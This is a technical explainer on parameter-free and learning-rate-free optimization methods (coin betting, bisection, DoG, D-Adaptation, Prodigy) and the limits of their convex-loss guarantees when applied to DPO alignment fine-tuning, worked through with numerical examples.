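# What parameter-free optimization theory can and cannot guarantee for alignment fine-tuning

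## Learning rates, preference training and the meaning of parameter-free

Parameter-free optimization is a branch of optimization theory that studies training algorithms that set their own step size. Machine-learning models learn through many small adjustments to their weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes, and somebody normally has to choose the step size, which controls how large those adjustments are. People usually choose it by training several times with different values and keeping the best run, which gets expensive when one run occupies a cluster of processors for days. A parameter-free method avoids most of that search. For a certain class of problems, it provably gets almost as close to the best solution as a method whose step size an expert chose with full knowledge of the problem.

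Alignment fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a language model that continues text into one that answers in ways people prefer. It too depends on a step size, as well as on settings that limit how far the model moves from where it started. Parameter-free theory does not automatically cover this stage, because its theorems assume that the loss is convex, its minimum lies at a finite distance, the noise in the gradients is well behaved, and the objective stays the same throughout training. Anyone who applies the theorems to alignment also assumes that a lower loss means people get more of what they want.

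### Gradient descent with noisy gradients

Training starts from a loss function f(w), a single number that measures how badly a model with weights w does on its data. The gradient of f at w is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, over and over:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t, and η scales the move. Optimization theorists call η the step size, and machine-learning researchers often call it the learning rate (Weissmann, 2026, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*).

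The function f(w) = w² has gradient 2w and its minimum at zero. Starting from w = 1, gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.1 moves the weight to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards zero. With η = 1, the weight alternates between −1 and 1 indefinitely. With any η above 1, it moves further from zero at every step. A very small value such as 0.0001 is safe, but it needs about 3,500 steps to cover half the distance.

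Computing the exact gradient would require a pass over the whole dataset at every step, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch instead. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The estimates are correct on average, but each one contains some error. This noise is a second reason to worry about η, because the errors cancel over time when steps are small, but each error can move the weights a lot when steps are large.

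Proofs about SGD need some assumption about the shape of the loss. Three properties come up constantly.

- A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols, f(tx + (1−t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1−t) f(y) for every t between 0 and 1. The function w² is convex, and sin w is not.
- A function is G-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than G times the distance moved: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ G‖x − y‖. The absolute value |w| is 1-Lipschitz. The function w² is not Lipschitz for any G, because it keeps getting steeper.
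- A function is L-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. The function w² is 2-smooth. The absolute value is not smooth at all, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

Parameter-free guarantees depend mainly on convexity. If f is convex, the gradient at any point gives a lower bound on f everywhere, so local information helps locate the minimum. Without convexity, the gradient only describes how f behaves near that point.

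### The best step and the distance hidden in it

The standard result about the learning rate η takes only a few lines to prove, and most of the later theory is a response to it. This version follows the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023). Suppose that the loss f is convex, that every noisy gradient has norm at most G, and that SGD runs for T steps with a constant η. Let w⋆ be the minimizer nearest to the starting point w₀, and let f⋆ = f(w⋆) and D = ‖w₀ − w⋆‖.

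The trick is to follow the squared distance to w⋆. Expanding the square after one step gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² = ‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − w⋆⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖²

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The middle term is progress. Averaged over the noise, gₜ equals the true gradient, and convexity then makes the inner product at least as large as f(wₜ) − f⋆, the amount by which the current loss exceeds the minimum. The last term is overshoot, and it is at most η²G². So on average each step shrinks the squared distance by at least 2η(f(wₜ) − f⋆), less η²G².

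Now add up all T steps. The intermediate distances cancel in pairs, which leaves D² at the start and a final squared distance that cannot be negative and so can go. Dividing by 2ηT gives a bound on the average excess loss along the run. By convexity once more, the average of all the weights visited, w̄, has a loss no higher than the average of their losses. Therefore, in expectation,

f(w̄) − f⋆ ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

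The first term shrinks as η grows: it is the price of steps too short to cover the distance D in the time available. The second grows with η and is the price of jitter. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which happens at

η = D/(G√T)

and the bound there is DG/√T.

With D = 10, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the best step size is 10/100 = 0.1 and the bound is also 0.1. With η = 1, ten times too large, the two terms of the bound are 0.005 and 0.5. With η = 0.01, ten times too small, they swap values. Either way the bound is 0.505, about five times worse. An error of a factor of two in either direction raises the bound by only a quarter, so the step size only needs to be roughly right. These are worst-case figures, and a particular loss can be less sensitive to the step size. Even with the best step size, a small error can take many steps to guarantee. Garrigos and Gower give D²G²/ε² as the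 number of steps that guarantees an error of ε, which is a million steps for an error of 0.01 in this example.

If the gradients were pure noise, T steps of length ηG in random directions would typically move the weights a distance of ηG√T from the start. The best η makes that typical distance equal to D, the distance from the start to the solution.

Of the three quantities in the formula, T is set by the budget, and an optimizer can estimate G from the size of its gradients during training. D is the distance to a point the run has not yet reached, so nobody knows it before training. Setting the best learning rate therefore requires a guess at how far the model must move. Leaving out the guess doesn't help. For η = 1/√T, which ignores both D and G, the handbook gives the bound (D² + G²)/(2√T), which grows with the square of the distance instead of in proportion to it. In the example, this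 choice is again the step of 0.01, with its error of 0.505.

### Training on preferences

In most optimization problems, the starting point has no special merit, and D is only a nuisance. But alignment fine-tuning starts from a model that already writes fluent, sensible text, and the people who train it have reasons to keep the new model close to the original.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) still describes the common recipe as standard. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers until it follows instructions. The resulting model becomes the reference model π₀, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. Next, a person or another model compares two answers to each prompt and marks the better one, which produces a preference pair. Below, y⁺ is the preferred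 answer and y⁻ is the rejected one.

To turn such marks into something trainable, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95 per cent. The assumption behind these figures is strong. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that it rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that such cycles occur in human preferences.

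Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use the pairs, fits a separate reward model to them and then trains the language model π to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL divergence measures how much two models' output distributions differ, as the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers that π produces. If every answer that π gives is twice as probable under π as under π₀, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats. The coefficient β is the amount of reward that offsets one nat of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

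This objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, derives it by dividing through by β and regrouping, which turns the whole expression into a KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. So the best model is

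π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal model is the reference model, reweighted by reward. How strongly it is reweighted depends on β. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 0.5 the better answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

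Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reads the same formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model, the reference and the pairs:

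L(π) = −average of log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and every pair contributes log 2 to the loss, whatever β is. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from rejected towards preferred answers, relative to the reference. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the model generates no new text during training. An optimizer can treat DPO as an ordinary loss over weights, so it is the natural place to try a method that sets its own learning rate.

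### Adaptive, parameter-free and the other labels

Several families of methods are meant to remove some of the learning-rate tuning, and their names are confusingly similar. One way to distinguish them is by which part of the formula D/(G√T) each one replaces.

Adaptive methods rescale their steps by the size of past gradients. A simple one is AdaGrad-Norm, which Orabona (2023), in *Normalized Gradients for All*, writes as

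ηₜ = α / √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₜ‖²)

If every gradient has length G, the denominator after T steps is exactly G√T. The rule therefore accounts for G and T automatically, but α replaces D and still has to be chosen, and its best value depends on D. Adam, the most popular optimizer for deep networks, also needs tuning, even though it rescales each weight's update separately. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) stress in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* that Adam still needs a base learning rate to set the overall scale of its updates.

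Parameter-free methods aim to work without knowing the distance D in advance. Orabona defines a method as parameter-free if its error shrinks like D/√T, up to logarithmic factors, on every convex function with bounded noisy gradients, without taking D as an input. The method may use the bound on the gradients. Orabona warns that "parameter-free" is a technical term and does not mean "without anything to tune". His example is the KT algorithm, which treats training as a series of bets on a coin. It starts with an imaginary stake, bets a fraction of its current wealth at each step, and moves the weights by the size of the bet. It has no learning rate, but the initial stake is still a parameter. Other methods estimate D directly from the path of the weights.

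Khaled and Jin (2024), in *Tuning-Free Stochastic Optimization*, define a tuning-free method as one that is given a lower and an upper bound for every unknown quantity, including G and the noise level, and matches perfectly tuned SGD up to a factor that is polylogarithmic (a power of a logarithm) in the number of steps and in the ratios between the bounds. If D is known only to lie between 0.01 and 1,000, the ratio is 100,000 but its logarithm is only 11.5, so loose bounds weaken the guarantee only slightly. An optimizer called DoG ("distance over gradients") is tuning-free as long as the weights cannot leave a bounded region. Khaled and Jin prove that no method can be tuning-free for convex losses in general on an unbounded domain. Under Orabona's definition, by contrast, a parameter-free method may be given the exact value of G, and its guarantee may hide extra terms that the tuning-free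 definition forbids.

Schedule-free methods let you stop a training run at any time. Most runs multiply the learning rate by a schedule that rises during a short warmup and then decays towards zero, so you have to choose the length of the run in advance. Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant of Adam, replaces the decay with averaging. It computes gradients at a point about nine-tenths of the way from the newest weights to a running average of the weights, and returns that average as the finished model. It still needs a warmup and a base learning rate (Defazio, 2026, *ScheduleFree+*). Defazio's new version removes the base learning rate through a separate addition, a step size computed from the gap between the current loss and the lowest attainable loss, so the unknown is now that minimum loss instead of D.

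The most ambitious label is hyperparameter-free. A hyperparameter is any setting of the training procedure that a person chooses, and Kasimbeg and colleagues call a training algorithm hyperparameter-free if it works well across many tasks without any setting being chosen for a particular task. This is a practical standard with no theorem behind it. The algorithm can have any number of settings, and it would count if values tuned once on handwritten digits also worked well for machine translation and other tasks. AdamW with one set of values frozen for all tasks is an attempt at such an algorithm, though Kasimbeg and colleagues find no truly hyperparameter-free algorithm in wide use. Most learning-rate-free optimizers, which apply parameter-free theory in practice, don't meet the standard on their own. D-Adaptation, Prodigy and Mechanic remove the base learning rate, but the recommended setup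 still includes a schedule, and the user still has to set weight decay and momentum.

Authors use these terms inconsistently. Attia and Koren (2024), in *How Free is Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization?*, use "parameter-free" for methods that receive a crude range for each unknown and match a well-tuned benchmark up to logarithmic factors, which is close to what Khaled and Jin call tuning-free. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fully Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization*, call a method only partially parameter-free if one of its inputs must satisfy a condition that nobody can check, such as an initial guess lying below the true D. *Revisiting Learning Rate Control* (2025) calls D-Adaptation, Prodigy and the coin-betting method COCOB "hyperparameter-free", although these methods still have other settings. Readers therefore have to check which inputs each method still takes.

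None of the methods removes β, because it is part of the loss the optimizer is given. The closed-form solution above depends on β but not on the learning rate η, which is a setting of the optimizer and affects how training approaches that solution. Rafailov and colleagues set the two separately. Their defaults were β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000001, and for a summarization task they raised β to 0.5 and changed nothing else. An optimizer that sets its own step size could be used with either value of β, but the optimal model would be different. The distance the optimizer had to estimate would usually differ too, since a smaller β puts the optimum further from the reference.

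The separation is less clean in practice than in theory. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces closeness to the reference only at the optimal solution, so a run that stops before reaching it, as most do, ends at a point that depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after practitioners discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. A low learning rate over a fixed number of steps also keeps a model near its starting point, even if no one chose it for that purpose. An optimizer that raises the rate automatically can let the model move further away even though β is unchanged.

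## How an optimizer can estimate the distance it has to travel

The best learning rate, D/(G√T), depends on a distance, D, that nobody can measure before training. Parameter-free methods use the weights the optimizer has visited, and the gradients it computed there, either to work without D or to estimate it, improving the estimate as training continues.

We can compare them on a one-dimensional problem, minimizing f(x) = |x − 10| from a start at x = 0, so that D = 10 and G = 1. The gradient is −1 to the left of 10 and +1 to the right. It is the same at 0 as at 9.9, so a single gradient gives the direction of the minimum but not its distance. Chen, Langford and Orabona (2020), in *Better Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization with ODE Updates for Coin-Betting*, use this function to show why nobody can expect a reliable estimate of D in advance.

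### Coin betting

Coin betting avoids estimating D at all. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on a series of coin flips. Each outcome cₜ is a number between −1 and 1. Before the flip the gambler stakes an amount xₜ, positive for heads and negative for tails, and never more than the money in hand. After T flips the gambler's wealth is

W = 1 + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_T x_T

This betting game becomes an optimizer if the stake xₜ is the current weight minus its starting value and the outcome cₜ is the negative gradient at that weight. With many weights, xₜ and cₜ become vectors and the products become inner products. The KT algorithm is named after the Krichevsky–Trofimov betting strategy, which stakes the fraction (c₁ + … + cₜ₋₁)/t of current wealth in round t. A long run of heads therefore increases the fraction staked on heads.

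On |x − 10|, the coin comes up heads while the weight x is below 10. The stakes, which are also the weight's positions, are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.88, 3.5, 6.56 and 12.38, so the weight passes the minimum in the seventh round without a learning rate. The gradient then changes sign, the gambler loses 12.38 of 14.44 units, and the next stake is only 1.29. The weight keeps swinging for some time, so the method returns the average of all the positions.

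Why should a rich gambler mean a small loss? Pick any comparison point u. Convexity gives f(xₜ) − f(u) ≤ gₜ(xₜ − u) in every round. Adding up the rounds, and writing S for the sum of all the outcomes, gives

total excess loss over u ≤ 1 + uS − W

Each unit of wealth lowers the maximum possible error by one unit. The KT strategy ends with wealth roughly exponential in S²/T, whatever order the outcomes arrive in, while uS grows only in proportion to S. Once S is well beyond √T, the wealth exceeds uS, so the right-hand side can never get much larger than |u|√T times the square root of a logarithm. Dividing by T gives an average error of about |u|/√T, up to the same logarithmic factor.

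Because the gambler chooses the bets without using u, the inequality holds for every comparison point at once, including the minimizer, however far away it is. By contrast, the bound for SGD with a fixed learning rate is good only for points at about the distance the learning rate was chosen for.

The user has to divide the gradients by some number L that they never exceed, because if an outcome could be larger than 1, one bad flip could take more than the gambler owns. Chen and colleagues also try to prevent overshooting with a variant called CODE, which splits each update into infinitely many tiny ones and stops when a linear model of the loss reaches a known floor, such as zero. On |x − 10|, the linear model reaches zero at x = 10, so no update can jump across the minimum.

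### Bisection over step sizes

In *Making SGD Parameter-Free*, Carmon and Hinder (2022) kept ordinary SGD with a constant step size and looked for a way to check, after each run, whether the step size had been good.

Let Q be the sum of the squared gradient norms over the run. When the gradients are exact, a step size is ideal if η = D/√Q, but nobody can check this even afterwards, because D is still unknown. Carmon and Hinder replace D with r, the largest distance from the starting point that the run reached. Their test compares η with

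r/√(αQ)

where α is a constant above 1, for example 3. If η is smaller than this number, the step size could have been larger. If η is bigger, the step size was too large. A step size close to the number is good.

The danger is that r might be far larger than D, because a run with huge steps also covers huge distances. The proof rules this out for any η that does not exceed the test value. With exact gradients and a convex loss, the squared distance to w⋆ grows by at most η²‖gₜ‖² in a step. Let d be the largest distance from w⋆ during the run. Then, with α = 3,

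d² ≤ D² + η²Q ≤ D² + r²/3

The triangle inequality gives r ≤ d + D. Substituting that and solving for d gives d ≤ 2D, so r ≤ 3D, which means the run cannot have gone further than three times the distance it needed to go. A value of r below D does no harm either, because Carmon and Hinder's version of the SGD bound has rD where the standard one has D².

The search for the right η can now proceed by repeatedly halving the range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each run on |x − 10| lasts 100 steps and the candidates range from 0.001 to 65.536, a factor of 65,536. The midpoint is 0.256. A run with that step size gets as far as 10.24, which gives a test value of 10.24/√300, or 0.59, so 0.256 is too small. The next two midpoints, 4.096 and 1.024, are too large. The fourth, 0.512, is slightly too small, and the procedure returns it. The ideal value, D/(G√T), is 1. The search takes six runs, including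 one for each end of the range, whereas trying every doubling from 0.001 to 65.536 would take 17.

The number of halvings grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the range, so even a very wide range needs few halvings. If the top of the range is still too small, an outer loop widens the range, first from a factor of 16 to 65,536 and then to 2²⁵⁶. When the gradients are noisy, the test needs a larger α and an extra term that contains a bound on the gradients. The final average is then within 6D of w⋆ with high probability, unless the smallest available step size was already too large.

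Ivgi, Hinder and Carmon (2023), in *DoG is SGD's Best Friend*, concede that this approach "leaves much to be desired" in practice, since it still amounts to running SGD several times. Lawrence, Kalinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, also estimate the distance D separately from the main training run. They minimize the loss on a sample of data plus a penalty on the norm of the solution, which gives D to within a constant factor. Their method needs no more data than one that was given D, but this guarantee does not extend to computation.

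### DoG

DoG applies the bisection test at every step of a single run. Ivgi and colleagues set the step size to whatever value makes the test come out equal at that moment:

ηₜ = rₜ / √(‖g₀‖² + … + ‖gₜ‖²)

Here rₜ is the largest distance from w₀ reached so far. This distance starts at zero, which would keep the weights from ever moving, so the user supplies a small length for the first move.

On |x − 10|, every gradient has length 1 and the denominator is √(t+1). As long as x is below 10, each step multiplies it by 1 + 1/√(t+1). With a first move of 0.01, the run goes like this:

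| Step t | Position | Estimate of D | Length of the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 0.58 |
| 27 | 9.78 | 9.78 | 1.85 |
| 28 | 11.63 | 11.63 | 2.16 |
| 29 | 9.47 | 11.63 | 2.12 |

The estimate grows more than a thousandfold in 28 steps, to 11.63. The position then oscillates around 10 in ever smaller moves and never reaches 11.63 again, so the estimate stays 16 per cent too high. After that, only the denominator of the step size changes. At step 10,000 the step size is 0.116, and the ideal constant step size for a run of that length is 0.1.

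Starting too small is much safer than starting too large. A first move a hundred times smaller delays the crossing only to step 60, but a first move of 1,000 would fix the estimate at 1,000 for the whole run, because the estimate is a maximum and cannot decrease. DoG's guarantee also applies to an average of the positions, each weighted by the estimate at the time, so the tiny early steps barely matter. Ivgi and colleagues report the same pattern on real models, where the estimate typically rises quickly for fewer than 1,000 steps and then levels off.

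### How DoG can run wild

The bisection test needs α above 1. The limit on how far a run can stray is 2α/(α − 1) times D, which goes to infinity as α approaches 1. DoG uses α = 1, so the proof of this limit does not cover it. Ivgi and colleagues chose that value because it is the theory's threshold and they expected the largest stable steps to work best.

If the gradients are pure noise of typical size G, an optimizer with step size η typically moves a distance of ηG√T in T steps. DoG divides this distance by G√T to set the new step size, which gives η again. Noise therefore leaves the step size unchanged, whatever its value, and the distance keeps growing.

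Ivgi and colleagues construct a convex function on which this happens without any noise at all. It has m coordinates, and its minimum is at zero:

f(x) = the largest of all the values xᵢ and −xᵢ/√m

Every coordinate of the starting point equals 10ε/√m, where ε is the length of the first move, so D is 10ε. Only one coordinate at a time determines the value of f, and the gradient points along that coordinate. DoG moves the coordinate by ε, which takes it past zero. It then no longer determines the maximum, so the next gradient points along a coordinate that has not moved yet. Each step is therefore at right angles to all the earlier ones. After t steps, the distance from the start is ε√t and the square root of the summed squared gradients is √t, so the step size is still ε.

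With a million coordinates, each one needs to move by 0.01ε but moves by ε. After a million steps, the weights are 1,000ε from where they started, which is 100 times the distance from the starting point to the solution.

Ivgi and colleagues prevent this with a variant named T-DoG, for "theoretical" or "tamed". It multiplies the sum under the root by 8⁴ and by the square of a slowly growing logarithm. With exact gradients of length 1, step t of DoG can increase the squared distance to w⋆ by about r²/t, and the sum of 1/t has no limit. Under T-DoG the increase is at most about r²/(4,096 t log²t), and the sum of 1/(t log²t) is finite. As long as r has stayed within 3D, the total increase is at most 9D²/4,096, which keeps the weights within 2D of the solution and hence within 3D of the start. With noisy gradients, the same limit of 3D holds with high probability if the first move was no longer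 than 3D.

The constant alone makes T-DoG's steps 64 times shorter than DoG's. Ivgi and colleagues found that multiplying DoG's steps by constants well below 1 made some models perform worse, and concluded that T-DoG would not work well in practice. People who use DoG therefore use the version without the 3D limit.

### D-Adaptation and the lower bound on D

DoG's estimate can be too high because it counts all movement, including movement that makes no progress. *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation* (Defazio and Mishchenko, 2023) introduced D-Adaptation, whose estimate cannot exceed D if the loss is convex and the gradients are exact. The proof takes four lines. Let a₀, …, aₙ be any positive numbers, and let every sum run over the steps k from 0 to n.

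1. No loss is below the minimum, so Σ aₖ(f(wₖ) − f⋆) ≥ 0.
2. By convexity, f(wₖ) − f⋆ ≤ ⟨gₖ, wₖ − w⋆⟩ at every step. Therefore Σ aₖ⟨gₖ, wₖ − w⋆⟩ ≥ 0.
3. Since wₖ − w⋆ equals (w₀ − w⋆) − (w₀ − wₖ), this rearranges to Σ aₖ⟨gₖ, w₀ − wₖ⟩ ≤ ⟨Σ aₖgₖ, w₀ − w⋆⟩.
4. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the right-hand side is at most ‖Σ aₖgₖ‖ · D.

Dividing gives

D ≥ d̂ = Σ aₖ⟨gₖ, w₀ − wₖ⟩ / ‖Σ aₖgₖ‖

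Every quantity on the right-hand side is available during training. D-Adaptation starts from a tiny guess d₀, recomputes d̂ after every step, and keeps the largest value so far as its estimate d. In the gradient-descent version, the step size is d/√(G² + ‖g₀‖² + … + ‖gₖ‖²).

Line 2 is the one that fails without convexity. On a convex loss, the negative gradient never points away from the minimizer. But a non-convex loss could have its lowest point one unit to the left of the start, behind a small hill, and slope gently downwards for a hundred units to the right. Gradient descent then moves right, away from the minimum. All the inner products in d̂ are positive, and by the end of the slope the formula gives a lower bound of about 50 on a distance that is really 1. The optimizer can't detect the error, because the calculation looks the same as on a convex loss.

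With noisy gradients, line 2 also holds only on average, so an unlucky batch can push d̂ above D, and the estimate never decreases. Defazio and Mishchenko prove their results for exact gradients and acknowledge that the theory does not directly cover the stochastic versions people use.

For gradient descent there is a simpler way to read the formula. If each aₖ is the step size at step k, then d̂ equals

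(‖wₙ₊₁ − w₀‖² − the sum of all squared step lengths) / (2‖wₙ₊₁ − w₀‖)

A hundred equal steps in a straight line give an estimate of just under half the distance covered. If the steps are all at right angles, the two terms in the numerator cancel by Pythagoras' theorem, and the estimate is zero. The kind of path that makes DoG unstable would therefore not increase this estimate.

The estimate may never reach the true distance, D. In a toy run on |x| that starts at x = 1 with d₀ = 0.1, it rises towards 1 and then stops. Defazio and Mishchenko prove that, under a mild assumption, the estimate eventually reaches at least D/(1 + √3), about 37 per cent of D. Once the steps are large enough, d̂ often falls and can become negative, in which case the optimizer keeps the earlier maximum.

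### Prodigy

D-Adaptation has a weakness early in training. While d is still tiny, the weights hardly move, but every gradient goes into the denominator at full size and makes all later steps shorter. Prodigy, from Mishchenko and Defazio (2023), in *Prodigy*, weights each squared gradient by the square of the estimate at the time:

ηₖ = dₖ² / √(dₖ²G² + d₀²‖g₀‖² + … + dₖ²‖gₖ‖²)

Suppose that d stays at 0.01 for 100 steps and then jumps to 1, with all gradients of length 1 and ignoring the G term. D-Adaptation's next step size is 1/√101, or about 0.1. In Prodigy, the first hundred gradients contribute only 0.01 to the sum, so the step size is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. The lower bound on D still holds because the proof works for any positive weights. Prodigy's weighting also improves the worst-case guarantee by replacing a factor of log(D/d₀) with its square root.

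For neural networks, Mishchenko and Defazio combine the estimate with Adam. Adam keeps one running average of the gradients, m, and another of their squares, v. Prodigy scales the gradients by d first and adds two running averages, r and s, for the numerator and denominator of d̂. In the update below, γ is the value of the schedule, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are Adam's decay constants, which most papers call β₁ and β₂:

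- m ← ρ₁m + (1 − ρ₁) d g
- v ← ρ₂v + (1 − ρ₂) d²g²
- r ← √ρ₂ r + (1 − √ρ₂) γd²⟨g, w₀ − w⟩
- s ← √ρ₂ s + (1 − √ρ₂) γd²g
- w ← w − γ d m/(√v + dε), with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero
- d ← the larger of d and r/‖s‖₁

The weight update uses the value d had before the last line. The norm ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of s. With this norm, d estimates the largest change that any single weight needs, rather than the ordinary distance. Since d appears in both m and √v, it roughly cancels in their ratio, and the remaining factor γd replaces Adam's learning rate.

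The Adam form also drops the √T from the formula D/(G√T). AdaGrad and DoG divide by the root of a sum of squared gradients, which grows with time and shrinks the steps. Adam divides by the root of an average, which doesn't grow, so the learning-rate schedule has to shrink the steps instead.

### What the user still has to supply

| Method | Starting value | Further requirements of the proofs | Other settings in practice |
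|---|---|---|---|
| Coin betting (KT) | Initial stake | Bound on the gradients | None in the basic form |
| Bisection | Smallest step size | Total number of steps; bound on the gradients if they are noisy | Several runs |
| DoG | Length of the first move | For T-DoG, a bound on the gradients at each visited point, the number of steps and a failure probability | Averaging of the weights |
| D-Adaptation | First guess d₀ | Exact gradients; for some results, G | Schedule, momentum |
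| Prodigy | First guess d₀ | Exact gradients and G | Schedule, Adam's decay constants |

The starting value is usually harmless, but it can be too large. In their vision experiments, Ivgi and colleagues set DoG's first move to about 0.01 per cent of the norm of the initial weights, assuming the solution was further away than that. When they fine-tuned language models, this assumption was wrong and some runs diverged. They cut the value a hundredfold, and one task needed an even smaller one. The solution of a language fine-tuning task can therefore lie so close to the initial weights that even a seemingly small first move is too long.

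Defazio and Mishchenko varied d₀ from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻² on twelve convex problems and saw no effect on the final accuracy. They recommend 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, since smaller values can round to zero in low-precision arithmetic. Their theorem requires d₀ ≤ D, which nobody can check in advance. D-Adaptation is therefore only partially parameter-free under Zhao and colleagues' definition, as is T-DoG because of its condition on the first move.

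D-Adaptation has a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the gradient bound G. One of Defazio and Mishchenko's guarantees for a fixed number of steps does use G, but they also give a version without it, which adds an error term that shrinks faster than the main one. Their SGD code uses the length of the first gradient in place of G. *Sign-SGD via Parameter-Free Optimization* (2025) therefore overstates its objection that D-Adaptation isn't parameter-free at all because its analysis relies on knowing G. The user still has to choose the schedule, which is a more substantial input.

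None of these inputs specifies how far the model should move. A tiny first step does not limit later movement, because under DoG, D-Adaptation and Prodigy the distance from the start can as much as double with each step, and 24 doublings turn a millionth into more than 10. Each method sets the permitted movement from the gradients alone. In preference training, w₀ is the reference model, so the numerator of DoG's step size is the largest distance the weights have moved from the reference so far. The larger that distance, the longer DoG makes the next step for a given history of gradients. T-DoG limits the distance to three times D, but D depends on where the loss has its minimum. If the loss keeps falling forever in some direction, D does not exist and the estimate has no distance to settle at.

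## What is proved, and proved impossible, for convex losses

All the methods in the table above need an input from the user, such as a bound on the gradients or a first guess below D. In early 2024, three pairs of researchers independently studied whether a better algorithm could avoid this. They found that, for convex losses with noisy gradients, an algorithm can perform nearly as well when only the distance D or only the gradient size G is unknown. When both are unknown, this requires a further assumption.

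### The price of adaptivity

*The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon and Hinder, 2024) measures how much worse an algorithm's error guarantee becomes when the user doesn't know D and G exactly. Suppose the user knows only that D lies between 1 and ρ, and G between 1 and ℓ. For each pair of values, the benchmark is the smallest worst-case error that an algorithm told both values can guarantee, which is about DG/√T. The price of adaptivity is the largest ratio, over all pairs, between the worst-case error of an algorithm given only the ranges and this benchmark. A price of 1 would mean that the algorithm does as well in the worst case as if it had been told both values.

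Suppose SGD uses a fixed step size, G = 1, and D could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000. The best compromise is a step size of 100/√T, which suits D = 100. At either end of the range, the standard bound for SGD is then about 50 times the benchmark. If an algorithm ignores the data and returns its starting point, its loss exceeds the minimum by at most DG, which is about √T times the benchmark. So a method whose excess loss can reach √T times the benchmark is, in the worst case, no better than not training.

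With constants left out, and up to that ceiling of √T, the known prices are:

| Unknown | Error measured | Lower limit on the price | Best known price |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Average over runs | √(log ρ) | √(log ρ) |
| D | At a fixed confidence level | √(log log ρ) | log log(ρT) |
| G | Average over runs | 1 | A constant |
| D and G, if no gradient exceeds G | At a fixed confidence level | min(ρ, ℓ)/√T | The same, up to logarithms |
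| D and G, if G bounds only the root mean square | At a fixed confidence level | min(ρ, ℓ) | The same, up to logarithms |

### An unknown distance alone

The √(log ρ) in the first row comes from a problem about a biased coin. A coin with a slight bias ε decides whether each sample's loss is |x| or |x − ρ|. The average loss has its minimum at 0, where the run starts, if the bias favours |x|, and at ρ if it favours |x − ρ|. The algorithm has T flips to infer the direction of the bias.

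Either mistake raises the loss by about ερ, but the benchmark is ρ/√T when the solution is far away and only 1/√T when it is near. Relative to the benchmark, wrongly moving to ρ is therefore ρ times as bad as wrongly staying near 0. To keep the excess loss low on average relative to the benchmark, the algorithm must wrongly move to ρ with probability at most about 1/ρ. T flips provide that much confidence only if the bias is at least about √(log ρ/T), whereas a bias of 1/√T is enough for ordinary confidence. The price of adaptivity is the ratio of these two biases, √(log ρ), which is small in practice. Widening the range of D from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100 million raises it only from 3.0 to 4.3.

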